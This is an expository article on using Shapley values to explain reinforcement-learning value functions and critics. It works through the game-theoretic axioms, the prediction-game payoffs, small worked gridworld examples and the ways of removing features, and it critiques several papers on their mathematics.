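# Shapley-value explanations of reinforcement learning value functions

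## What are value functions and Shapley values?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Many agents use a value function, which takes a description of the current situation and returns a single number estimating the reward still to come. In practice, a neural network often computes that number from many inputs, and inspecting the network doesn't show which inputs raised the estimate and which lowered it. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Applied to a value function, they divide the estimate among its inputs. The two theories developed separately, and "value" means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a player's share of the payoff in game theory.

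### Return, policy and value

At each time step $t$ the agent observes the state $S_t$ of its environment and takes an action $A_t$. The environment answers with a numerical reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state. A state usually consists of several state features, for example the x and y coordinates of a robot, or the nine squares of a tic-tac-toe board. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. What the agent tries to make large is the return, a discounted total in which each reward counts for less the later it arrives:

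$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a late reward counts relative to an early one. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the return.

Chance enters through the environment and often through the policy too, so the same state can lead to different returns on different occasions. A value function averages over them. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives the standard definitions:

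$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid A_t = a,\; S_t = s]$$

$$\mathrm{Adv}_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

The state-value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, even if $\pi$ would not choose it, and then follows $\pi$. The advantage, $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, measures how much better or worse it is to take $a$ first than to follow $\pi$ from the start. The advantage averages to zero over actions drawn from $\pi$, because $V_\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q_\pi(s,a)$ over those actions.

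In one of Murphy's examples, an agent stands in a vertical corridor of three squares and can move up or down. Leaving the corridor at the bottom earns a reward of 1, leaving it at the top earns nothing, and either exit ends the episode. The best policy is to walk down. Under this policy, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the bottom square has a state value of 1, the middle square 0.9 and the top square 0.81. If the agent in the middle square takes one step up before walking down, it collects the same reward two steps later, so the action value of "up" is $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$ and its advantage is $0.729 - 0.9 = -0.171$. With $\gamma = 1$, both actions in the middle square have a value of 1. A value function therefore depends on the discount factor and the policy as well as the state, and an explanation of its output applies to one combination of the three.

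Most practical problems have too many states to compute these averages exactly, so engineers train an approximation called the critic, which is usually a neural network. After each step, the training algorithm moves the critic's estimate for the state just left, $\hat V(s_t)$, towards the target $r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1})$, which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping because the target contains the critic's own output. Murphy notes that the procedure may diverge with nonlinear approximators such as neural networks. The critic's output is thus an estimate of $V_\pi(s)$ and can be wrong, and a method that divides this output among the state features also divides any error it contains.

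### Dividing a payoff among players

A cooperative game has a set $\mathcal{F}$ of $n$ players and a characteristic function $v$, which assigns a payoff $v(\mathcal{C})$ to every coalition (subset of players) $\mathcal{C}$. All $n$ players together earn $v(\mathcal{F})$. The problem is to determine how much of this payoff each player contributed, when a player's contribution depends on which players have already joined.

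Lloyd Shapley's answer, which he published in 1953, was to average over all the possibilities. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a coalition without player $i$. The marginal contribution of $i$ to $\mathcal{C}$ is the change in payoff when $i$ joins, $v(\mathcal{C} \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathcal{C})$, and the Shapley value $\phi_i$ is a weighted average of these changes:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{\mathcal{C} \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|\mathcal{C}|!\,(n - |\mathcal{C}| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(\mathcal{C} \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathcal{C})\bigr]$$

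The weights look arbitrary until one imagines the players entering a room one at a time. There are $n!$ orders in which they can do so. In $|\mathcal{C}|!\,(n-|\mathcal{C}|-1)!$ of them, the players already present when $i$ arrives are exactly the members of $\mathcal{C}$. The fraction in the formula is therefore the probability that $i$ meets coalition $\mathcal{C}$ on entering, if all orders are equally likely. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, used this second form as his definition, because it is convenient for calculation:

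$$\phi_i(v) = \mathbb{E}_{O}\bigl[v(P_i(O) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i(O))\bigr]$$

Here $O$ is a random ordering of the players and $P_i(O)$ is the set of those who come before $i$.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates Shapley values with a vote in a 100-member parliament. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, and party C holds 2. A motion needs a simple majority of 51 votes. A coalition has payoff 1 if it can pass the motion and 0 if it cannot. No party can pass it alone, but any two can. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always raises the payoff from 0 to 1, and the first and third leave it unchanged. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of $2/6 = 1/3$.

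The coalition form gives the same answer. Party C adds 1 when it joins A alone or B alone, and each case has weight $1/6$. It adds nothing to the empty coalition or to A and B together, so the sum is again $1/3$. The party with 2 seats has as much influence on the vote as a party with 49.

Shapley's 1967 paper describes a market in which some traders each own a left glove, others each own a right glove, and only a pair can be sold, for one dollar. With one left glove and two right gloves, the Shapley value is two thirds of a dollar for the owner of the left glove and one sixth for each owner of a right glove. The owners of the right gloves split the smaller share because either glove can complete the pair. Two features of a state can be interchangeable in the same way when they supply the same information.

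### Four axioms, and what they leave open

Other averages are possible, and the usual argument for this one is axiomatic. Suppose $\phi$ is any rule that turns a characteristic function into one number per player. Four requirements seem reasonable for a fair division.

- Efficiency: the players' shares add up to the whole difference that the players make, $\sum_{i} \phi_i(v) = v(\mathcal{F}) - v(\emptyset)$.
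- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two games $u$ and $v$, each player's share is the same weighted sum of the shares in the two, $\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta v) = \alpha \phi_i(u) + \beta \phi_i(v)$.
- Symmetry: two players who always contribute equally receive equal shares, so $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$ if $v(\mathcal{C} \cup \{i\}) = v(\mathcal{C} \cup \{j\})$ for every $\mathcal{C}$ that contains neither.
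- Nullity: a player who never changes the payoff receives nothing, so $\phi_i(v) = 0$ if $v(\mathcal{C} \cup \{i\}) = v(\mathcal{C})$ for every $\mathcal{C}$ without $i$.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule meets all four. To see why, let $u_T$ be the unanimity game for a non-empty set of players $T$, which assigns 1 to every coalition that includes all of $T$ and 0 to every other. The players outside $T$ are null and get nothing. Those inside are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets $1/|T|$. Every game in which the empty coalition has value zero can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, so linearity determines each player's share. For example, the parliamentary vote is $u_{AB} + u_{AC} + u_{BC} - 2u_{ABC}$, so party A's share is $1/2 + 1/2 + 0 - 2/3 = 1/3$, as before.

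In classical game theory, the empty coalition has a payoff of zero. When the players are features, its payoff $v(\emptyset)$, called the baseline, is usually not zero, because a model can still make some prediction without any of them. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out that subtracting the baseline from every coalition's payoff does not change any marginal contribution. The attributions therefore sum to the difference between the full payoff and the baseline. An attribution can be negative, which means that the feature lowered the payoff. Some treatments of cooperative games assume that merging two coalitions never lowers their total payoff, but Beechey and colleagues drop this assumption because it does not hold for features and the Shapley value does not need it.

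Nullity does not follow from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Dividing the total equally among all players satisfies those three axioms but violates nullity. *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) replaces nullity with a weaker axiom, under which adding a game in which a player is null may change that player's share, but only by an amount that depends on the added game's total payoff. For three or more players, the rules that satisfy this axiom and the other three are exactly the mixtures $\alpha\,\phi^{\mathrm{equal}} + (1-\alpha)\,\phi^{\mathrm{Shapley}}$, where $\alpha$ can be any real number. The mistake may come from Shapley's original list of three axioms, reproduced in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, in which the first axiom combined efficiency and nullity.

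Nullity seems reasonable for explanations, since it is hard to see why an explanation should credit a feature that never makes any difference. It is open to dispute as a principle for sharing income, where Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues observe that it would justify excluding unemployed people from any share of national income. That objection does not apply to state features, which have no needs.

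The axioms determine how to divide the payoffs of a game once its characteristic function is given, but not whether it is the right game. Suppose the same parliament, with the same seats, votes on a constitutional amendment that needs a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes. A and B can now pass it together, and no coalition can pass it without both of them, so party C has become a null player.

| Party | Seats | Shapley value, 51 votes needed | Shapley value, 67 votes needed | Equal division, either rule |
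|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B | 49 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Both Shapley columns satisfy all four axioms. Which one describes party C's influence depends on which vote is meant, and that can't be derived from a theorem about fair division. Shapley recognized this limitation, warning in 1967 that a characteristic function does not always describe a game adequately, for instance when a coalition's opponents could make threats that would harm themselves if carried out. When the players are features, the difficulty is defining the model's payoff when only some of its inputs are available, and several definitions are defensible.

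### From game theory to machine learning

Economists and political scientists had used Shapley values for decades before anyone applied them to statistical models. Lipovetsky and Conklin did so in 2001, in some of the earliest work that *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) cites on the method's adoption. Earlier applications explained a model's overall accuracy, but from 2009 onwards Štrumbelj, Kononenko and their co-workers used Shapley values to explain single predictions. In this use, the players are the feature values of one input, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a particular wine, and the payoff is the model's prediction of that wine's quality.

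Štrumbelj and colleagues first computed a coalition's payoff by retraining the model on only the features in that coalition. This takes one model per subset, or 1,024 models for ten features, and each added feature doubles the number. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko kept the original model and averaged its predictions over values of the unknown features drawn at random from data. They also sampled coalitions at random instead of evaluating all of them. Lundberg and Lee built on this work in 2017 with SHAP, a Python package that estimates Shapley values for any machine learning model. One of its methods estimates the attributions of all features at once by solving a weighted least-squares problem.

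Software packages such as SHAP treat a critic like any other model that maps features to a number. Applied researchers began to run SHAP on agents' policies in 2019 and on state-value functions in 2020. Beechey and colleagues object that this early work never examined what the resulting numbers mean in reinforcement learning, and they developed SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) in response. Their objection has some force because, unlike a model of wine quality, a critic predicts the results of following a policy, and that policy typically acts on the same features that the critic takes as input.

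### Two functions with one name

The term "value function" can confuse newcomers because it has two meanings in this literature. Many authors use it for the characteristic function of a cooperative game, while in reinforcement learning it means $V$ or $Q$. Beechey and colleagues' 2023 paper uses the term "characteristic value function" in games whose payoffs come from a reinforcement learning value function. Their 2025 paper drops the phrase but uses the letter $v$ for both functions. A sentence such as "the value function is zero for the empty set" makes sense only to a reader who already knows which function is meant.

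Below, "value function" always means $V(s)$ or $Q(s,a)$, the expected return, and "critic" means a learned approximation of a value function. The "characteristic function", written with a small $v$, gives each coalition its payoff. It takes a set of features as input, whereas $V$ takes a state. "Baseline" means the payoff $v(\emptyset)$ of the empty coalition. Murphy and other writers on reinforcement learning instead use "baseline" for the ordinary return against which the advantage compares an action.

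## How is one value estimate divided among the features of a state?

A critic takes a complete state as input, but Shapley's formula also requires a payoff for every incomplete state, in which an observer knows only some of the features. Beechey and colleagues obtain these payoffs from a game they call the prediction game. Its players are the features of one state $s$, and a coalition's payoff is the return that an observer would predict from the features in that coalition alone.

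### Payoffs for incomplete states

Let $s_{\mathcal{C}}$ stand for the values that the features in coalition $\mathcal{C}$ take in state $s$, and let $\hat V^\pi$ be the critic for policy $\pi$. The characteristic function of the prediction game is

$$v_s(\mathcal{C}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V^\pi(S) \mid S_{\mathcal{C}} = s_{\mathcal{C}}\bigr] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_{\mathcal{C}})\,\hat V^\pi(s')$$

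The sum runs over the non-terminal states. The weight $p^\pi(s' \mid s_{\mathcal{C}})$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given that the known features have the same values as in $s$. These weights come from the occupancy distribution, which describes how often the agent visits each state. To compute a payoff, one keeps only the states that match $s$ on every known feature, rescales their visit frequencies to sum to 1, and uses them as weights to average the critic's outputs.

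If the observer knows every feature, $s$ is the only possible state, and the payoff is the critic's output for $s$. If the observer knows no features, every state remains possible, so the baseline is the critic's average output over the states that the agent visits. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) uses the same definition and allows the estimate to be either the agent's or that of someone watching the agent.

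There are other ways to treat unknown features, but this one has a statistical argument behind it. Write $u(S_{\mathcal{C}})$ for the conditional average above, and let $g$ be any other rule that predicts the critic's output from the features in $\mathcal{C}$ alone. The mean squared error of $g$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat V^\pi(S) - g(S_{\mathcal{C}}))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat V^\pi(S) - u(S_{\mathcal{C}}))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(u(S_{\mathcal{C}}) - g(S_{\mathcal{C}}))^2\bigr]$$

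The first part does not depend on $g$, and the second is zero when $g = u$. The payoff is therefore the best available guess at the critic's output if guesses are judged by squared error. Under absolute error, the best guess would be a median, and the resulting game would lose some convenient properties of averages.

For action values the formula changes in only one place:

$$v_{s,a}(\mathcal{C}) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_{\mathcal{C}})\,\hat Q^\pi(s',a)$$

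The action $a$ stays fixed throughout the sum, even in states where $\pi$ would choose a different action. The weights are still those of an agent that follows $\pi$.

### A grid with four states

Beechey and colleagues introduced Gridworld-A in 2023, an example small enough to calculate every step by hand. The grid is two squares wide and three squares tall. An agent starts in either of the two bottom squares with equal probability and can move north, south, east or west. Each move gives a reward of −1, including an attempt to leave the grid, which leaves the agent where it was. A move into the top row earns an extra 10 and ends the episode. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), and the state features are the coordinates $x$ and $y$.

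States 1 and 2 are the bottom squares, and states 3 and 4 are the squares above them. The best policy is to go north everywhere. This takes two moves from the bottom row, for a return of $10 - 2 = 8$, and one move from the middle row, for a return of 9. The optimal action value $Q^*(s, \text{North})$ is therefore 8 in states 1 and 2 and 9 in states 3 and 4. The agent visits all four states equally often, since every episode passes through one bottom square and the square above it.

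State 1 has $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. With two features there are four coalitions:

| Known features | States that match | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 |
| $x = 1$ | 1, 3 | 8.5 |
| $y = 1$ | 1, 2 | 8 |
| $x = 1$ and $y = 1$ | 1 | 8 |

The features can be added in two orders, each with probability $1/2$. In both orders, adding $y$ changes the payoff from 8.5 to 8, and adding the $x$ coordinate changes nothing.

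$$\phi_y = \tfrac12(8 - 8.5) + \tfrac12(8 - 8.5) = -0.5 \qquad \phi_x = \tfrac12(8.5 - 8.5) + \tfrac12(8 - 8) = 0$$

Efficiency holds, because the attributions add up to $-0.5$, which is the estimate of 8 minus the baseline of 8.5.

The $-0.5$ for $y$ means that learning the agent is in the bottom row lowers the best guess of its return by half a unit of reward, compared with a guess based only on how the agent usually moves about the grid. It does not mean that the agent loses half a unit by observing $y$, since it would go north and collect 8 from this square anyway. The zero for $x$ means that the left and right columns have the same values, so learning the column does not help to predict the return.

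By the same calculation, $y$ receives $-0.5$ in state 2 and $+0.5$ in states 3 and 4, so its attributions average to zero over the four equally visited states. Beechey and colleagues prove that the mean attribution is zero for every feature, critic and policy. Every coalition's payoff, averaged over all the states the agent visits, equals the critic's overall average, so the marginal contributions average to zero. An analyst who wants to know which features matter most across many states therefore can't use the mean attribution and needs a measure such as the mean absolute attribution.

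Gridworld-A is unusually simple because one feature contains all the information. In another example, a car passes two junctions on the way to its destination. The sign at the first points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The estimated returns are again 8 and 9, with a baseline of 8.5. Either the arrow or the distance alone identifies the junction, so the two features split the 0.5 difference from the baseline equally, and each receives $-0.25$ at the first junction.

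Attributions can also be large when the estimate is unremarkable. The same paper describes a game with two dice, in which the player may re-roll either die, both or neither. After each decision the episode ends with probability 0.5, and the player earns 1 if the dice then total at least 10. For a roll of 3 and 6 the estimate is 0.67, almost the same as the baseline of 0.66. Knowing only the 3 gives a prediction of 0.45, and knowing only the 6 gives 0.90. The attributions are

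$$\phi_3 = \tfrac12(0.45 - 0.66) + \tfrac12(0.67 - 0.90) = -0.22$$

$$\phi_6 = \tfrac12(0.90 - 0.66) + \tfrac12(0.67 - 0.45) = 0.23$$

The contributions of the two dice nearly cancel, so someone who saw only the estimate would know that the position is average but not that it combines a bad die with a good one.

### Why one action rather than another

People who study an agent often want to know why it rates one action above another, which is a question about the difference $\hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,b)$. Linearity answers it without any new computation. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so for every coalition

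$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat Q(S,a) - \hat Q(S,b) \mid S_{\mathcal{C}} = s_{\mathcal{C}}\bigr] = v_{s,a}(\mathcal{C}) - v_{s,b}(\mathcal{C})$$

The linearity axiom then gives each feature the difference between its two attributions, $\phi_i(v_{s,a}) - \phi_i(v_{s,b})$. This result also depends on the previous step, which would fail if the payoffs were medians instead of averages, even though the Shapley value would still be linear.

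The rules of Gridworld-A also determine the values of the other actions. Going east, west or south takes one move. Going east or west leaves the agent in the same row, and going south leaves it in the bottom row, wherever it started. The table shows the attributions for state 1, and $x$ receives zero in every line.

| Quantity | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Baseline | Attribution to $y$ |
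|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$, North | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| $Q^*$, East or West | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| $Q^*$, South | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| North minus East | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| North minus South | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The agent's row lowers the estimates for north and east by the same amount, so it does not contribute to the preference for north over east. It does contribute to the preference for north over south, which is 2 points in the middle row, where going south undoes a step, and 1 point in the bottom row, where going south bumps the agent into the edge. An explanation of $Q^*(s,\text{North})$ alone could not show that the row contributes to one preference and not the other.

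The same rule covers advantages, since $\hat Q(s,a) - \hat V(s)$ is also a difference. Although $V_\pi$ averages $Q_\pi$ over the policy's actions, its attributions are generally not the same average of the attributions for $Q_\pi$, because linearity requires fixed weights and the policy's probabilities change from state to state. Suppose the only feature is a traffic light that is red half the time. Stopping is worth 1 at red and 0 at green, and driving on is worth 0 at red and 1 at green. An agent that always chooses correctly has a state value of 1 at both colours, so the light receives 0 in an explanation of $V_\pi$. At red, the agent stops, and the light receives $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$ in an explanation of $Q_\pi$ for stopping.

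Subtraction also requires both terms to use the same weights. This condition can fail in board games, where a move may be legal in some of the matching states and illegal in others. If the analyst drops the illegal cases separately for each move, the two payoffs are averages over different states, and their difference no longer describes a preference between the moves. Comparing two policies is similarly complicated. Beechey and colleagues state their linearity axiom for the predicted returns of two policies, and the attributions do add up, but each policy has its own occupancy distribution.

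Rewards can be split in the same way as actions. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes methods that explain the difference between two actions in terms of reward components, such as a cost and a bonus. Each component has its own value function, and these add up to the full value function, so the two kinds of explanation can be combined using the linearity of Shapley values. In Gridworld-A, going north always earns the bonus of 10 eventually, so the bonus contributes nothing to the attribution for $y$. The movement costs are $-2$ in the bottom row and $-1$ in the middle row, averaging $-1.5$. The attribution of $-0.5$ to $y$ in state 1 therefore comes entirely from the cost of moving.

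### Averages of critics, and minimums

Many agents use more than one critic because a single critic tends to overestimate. If an agent uses the mean of several critics' estimates, each feature's attribution is the mean of its attributions for the individual critics. For example, Averaged-DQN, which *FlowCritic* (2025) lists among earlier multi-critic methods, averages the estimates from a sequence of past versions of its network to make the training target less variable.

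Other algorithms take the minimum, including soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for continuous control that uses the lower of two value estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that SAC does this because an overestimate can pull the policy towards actions that only look valuable, whereas an underestimate usually just slows learning.

Linearity does not apply to the minimum of two critics, because a minimum is not a weighted sum. Consider a delivery robot with two features, whether its path is clear and whether its battery is charged, where all four combinations occur equally often. The first critic outputs 1 if the path is clear and 0 if it is blocked. The second outputs 1 if the battery is charged and 0 if it is flat. The attributions for a state with a clear path and a flat battery are as follows.

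| Estimate | Output | Baseline | Clear path | Flat battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First critic | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Second critic | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.25 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.75 | +0.375 | −0.125 |

Only the line for the mean can be obtained by averaging the first two. The second critic supplies the minimum in this state, but its attributions differ from those for the minimum. They assign the path 0, while the correct value is $+0.125$. The difference comes from the payoffs of the smaller coalitions. If an observer knows only that the path is clear, the minimum is 1 when the battery is charged and 0 when it is flat, an average of 0.5. If the observer knows nothing, the minimum is 1 in one state out of four, an average of 0.25. Learning that the path is clear therefore raises the prediction, even though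 the path does not affect the minimum once the battery is known to be flat.

Linearity still shows where the discrepancy comes from. For any two numbers, the minimum equals their mean minus half the distance between them:

$$\min(\hat Q_1, \hat Q_2) = \tfrac12(\hat Q_1 + \hat Q_2) - \tfrac12\,|\hat Q_1 - \hat Q_2|$$

The attribution of the minimum is therefore the averaged attribution minus half the attribution of the critics' disagreement. In the robot's state the disagreement is 1, compared with an average disagreement of 0.5, and each feature receives $+0.25$ of the difference. Subtracting half of that from $+0.25$ and $-0.25$ gives the $+0.125$ and $-0.375$ in the table. When two critics nearly agree everywhere, averaging their attributions does little harm. When they disagree, the analyst has to compute the minimum's payoffs from scratch.

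*Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its policy on an advantage equal to the minimum of two critics minus a separate state-value estimate. An analyst can subtract the attributions for the state-value estimate directly, but the minimum needs its own calculation. The algorithm then divides the advantage by the spread of the advantages in the current state and clips extreme results, and neither operation is linear across states. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) replaces SAC's minimum with the mean or the maximum of the two critics, and finds that either can considerably improve agents with small policy networks. An analyst could explain the mean by averaging the two critics' attributions, but the maximum would need its own calculation.

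Some researchers doubt that linearity is a good requirement. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that linearity suits models whose features have separate, additive effects, but is of little help in finding which change to the inputs would most change the output of other models. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) gives a numerical counterexample with two games of four players. In each game, adding the players in order of their Shapley values, highest first, produces the largest possible total of the payoffs after each addition. In the sum of the two games, the order given by the summed Shapley values produces the smallest total of all 24 possible orders.

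The counterexample shows that a ranking of features that works well for each of two critics can work badly for their average, even though the summed attributions still divide the summed payoff exactly as the axioms require. The payoffs are arbitrary numbers found by a random search, and how often real critics produce similar ones is an open question.

### Counterfactual Shapley Values

Attempts to explain why an agent prefers one action to another predate the use of Shapley values for this purpose. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) trains an agent to predict several meaningful properties of its own future for each action, and to compute the action's value from these predictions. To explain a preference for $a$ over $b$, the method subtracts one set of predictions from the other and weights each difference so that the weighted differences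 add up exactly to $\hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s,b)$. The weights come from integrated gradients, which follows the slope of the computed value along the line from one set of predictions to the other. The explanation can then be shortened to the few advantages of $a$ that are enough to outweigh its disadvantages. This method divides the preference among expected consequences, while the prediction game divides it among features of the present state.

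Shi and Liu (2025), in *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, divide the preference among state features. Their method first appeared in a preprint, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and has two characteristic functions. Let $a^*$ be the optimal action in state $s$, and let $Q_{\mathcal{C}}(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ when only the features in $\mathcal{C}$ are available. The counterfactual difference compares the optimal action with one alternative, and the average counterfactual difference compares it with all of them:

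$$v^{\mathrm{CD}}(\mathcal{C}) = Q_{\mathcal{C}}(s,a^*) - Q_{\mathcal{C}}(s,a)$$

$$v^{\mathrm{ACD}}(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \neq a^*}\bigl[Q_{\mathcal{C}}(s,a^*) - Q_{\mathcal{C}}(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Features with positive attributions widen the optimal action's lead, and those with negative attributions narrow it. "Counterfactual" refers to the action the agent did not take. The method does not model what would have happened if a feature had been different.

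Shi and Liu tested the method in three standard small environments: a gridworld; FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a frozen lake without falling through a hole; and Taxi, in which it collects a passenger and drives to a destination. They conclude that the method makes the agents more transparent and quantifies the differences between decisions. The preprint's results table also lists ordinary Shapley values for each action. Apart from rounding, the counterfactual differences equal the differences between these values, and the linearity of Shapley values guarantees this equality in any environment. The first characteristic function is therefore a convenient way to present attributions that an analyst could already have obtained by subtraction.

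The preprint is inconsistent about the summary that the second function adds. Its formula divides by the number of all actions, but its reported results are averages over the non-optimal actions only. In state 1 of Gridworld-A, using the conditional payoffs from earlier, the attributions to $y$ for north against east, west and south are 0, 0 and $-0.5$. Their average is $-1/6$ when divided by three and $-1/8$ when divided by four. The choice of divisor does not change the sign of an attribution or the ranking of features within an environment, but it does affect comparisons between environments with different numbers of actions. With the larger divisor, the payoff is how much better the optimal action is than a first action chosen at random. The ordinary Shapley values quoted in the preprint's text for three example states also differ from those in its table, so its individual figures need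 some caution.

An average over alternatives can also hide the comparison that matters. In the same grid square, $y$ has no effect on two of the three preferences. All of the $-1/6$ comes from south, but the average alone doesn't show this. The name is also easy to confuse with *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), which uses Shapley values to separate the part of a result due to an agent's policy from the part due to chance in the environment.

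Shi and Liu's payoffs also differ from those of the prediction game because they learn the action values again for each coalition instead of averaging an existing critic over matching states, much as Štrumbelj and colleagues at first retrained their prediction models. An agent that learns without a feature may also learn to act differently, in which case $Q_{\mathcal{C}}$ predicts the return of a different policy from the one being explained.

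## What can it mean to remove a feature from a state?

A feature can be removed by learning new action values for every coalition, as Shi and Liu do, or by averaging the outputs of an existing critic, as in the prediction game. The critic produces an output only for complete states, so it provides no basis for choosing between the two.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 methods that explain machine learning models by withholding features. It describes each method by how it removes features, which model output it examines, and how it summarizes the results into an explanation. Shapley values specify only how to summarize the results, so using them to explain a critic's value estimate still requires choosing how to remove features.

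Covert and colleagues place two conditions on a removal rule. When every feature is known, the payoff must equal the model's ordinary output, and the payoff must never depend on the values of unknown features. LIME, a popular explanation package, violates the second condition for tabular data because it replaces a removed category with a different one. If a traffic light is either red or green, removing "red" always inserts "green", so the payoff still depends on the colour. With $n$ features, the two conditions fix the payoff of the full coalition, and the analyst must choose the other $2^n - 1$.

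### Retraining without the feature

The most literal way to remove a feature is to train a new model on the remaining features. This is well justified in supervised learning, where a model that minimises squared error on the features in $\mathcal{C}$ predicts the average label given those features. If the full model is also optimal, this equals the average of its predictions over cases with the same values of those features, so retraining and conditional averaging give the same payoffs.

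In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) checked this on survey data about drug use, where ten yes-or-no features predict whether a person has taken LSD. They trained 1,024 random forests, one per coalition, and computed how much each feature added to accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single forest trained on all ten features.

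The argument does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where an analyst could retrain the whole agent or only its critic. Retraining the agent can change its policy. In the traffic light example, an agent that sees the light always earns 1, so the light receives 0 in an explanation of $V_\pi$. An agent trained without seeing the light would earn 0.5 on average, so the light would receive $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$. This difference measures how much the light is worth to a learner, but it does not divide up the original agent's estimate.

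Beechey and colleagues raise two further objections to relearning a policy on partial states. Learning may fail to converge, because different states look identical to the agent. If the original policy was suboptimal, or was not learned from rewards, the new policy solves a different problem and may bear little relation to the original.

Retraining only the critic avoids the change of policy but has a subtler problem. Take Gridworld-A, with an agent that always goes north and a new critic that sees only the $x$ coordinate. The squares in a column now look the same. If the critic learns from complete returns, it averages 8 and 9 and arrives at 8.5, which is the conditional payoff. With bootstrapping, the target is $-1 + v$ from the bottom square and 9 from the middle square, where $v$ is the critic's own estimate for the column. The estimate settles where

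$$v = \tfrac12(v - 1) + \tfrac12 \cdot 9, \qquad \text{so } v = 8$$

The bootstrapped critic behaves as if every move had an even chance of ending the episode, in which case the episode would last two moves on average. The agent actually needs an average of 1.5 moves from a randomly chosen visited square. Training converges here, but to the wrong average, and the attribution to $y$ in state 1 changes from $-0.5$ to 0.

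### Inserting a placeholder

A much cheaper rule keeps the critic and overwrites each unknown feature with a fixed value $r_i$:

$$v_s(\mathcal{C}) = \hat V^\pi(s_{\mathcal{C}}, r_{\bar{\mathcal{C}}})$$

Here $\bar{\mathcal{C}}$ is the set of unknown features. Each payoff takes one evaluation of the critic and requires no data. The attributions divide the difference between the critic's estimates for $s$ and the reference state $r$ among the features, which is useful if somebody wants to compare $s$ with $r$.

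Often $r$ is a row of zeros, and zero may already have a meaning in the state encoding. Suppose a tic-tac-toe program encodes X as 1, O as −1 and an empty square as 0. "Removing" a square then marks it as empty in the critic's input. A square that is already empty therefore always receives an attribution of zero, even if its emptiness decides the game. Covert and colleagues observed the same effect in a classifier of handwritten digits. The blank area at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, but black pixels had the value zero, so an explanation that replaced removed pixels with zeros could only give that area an attribution of zero.

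A common alternative is to replace each unknown feature with its mean. If the critic is linear, this gives the same payoff as averaging the critic's outputs over the unknown features' values. The optimal value of going north in Gridworld-A is linear, $7 + y$, so the mean row of 1.5 gives the same baseline as averaging, 8.5, even though no such row exists. Neural networks are rarely linear, so the two payoffs can differ. The mean of a yes-or-no feature can also be an input, such as 0.5, that the network has never received.

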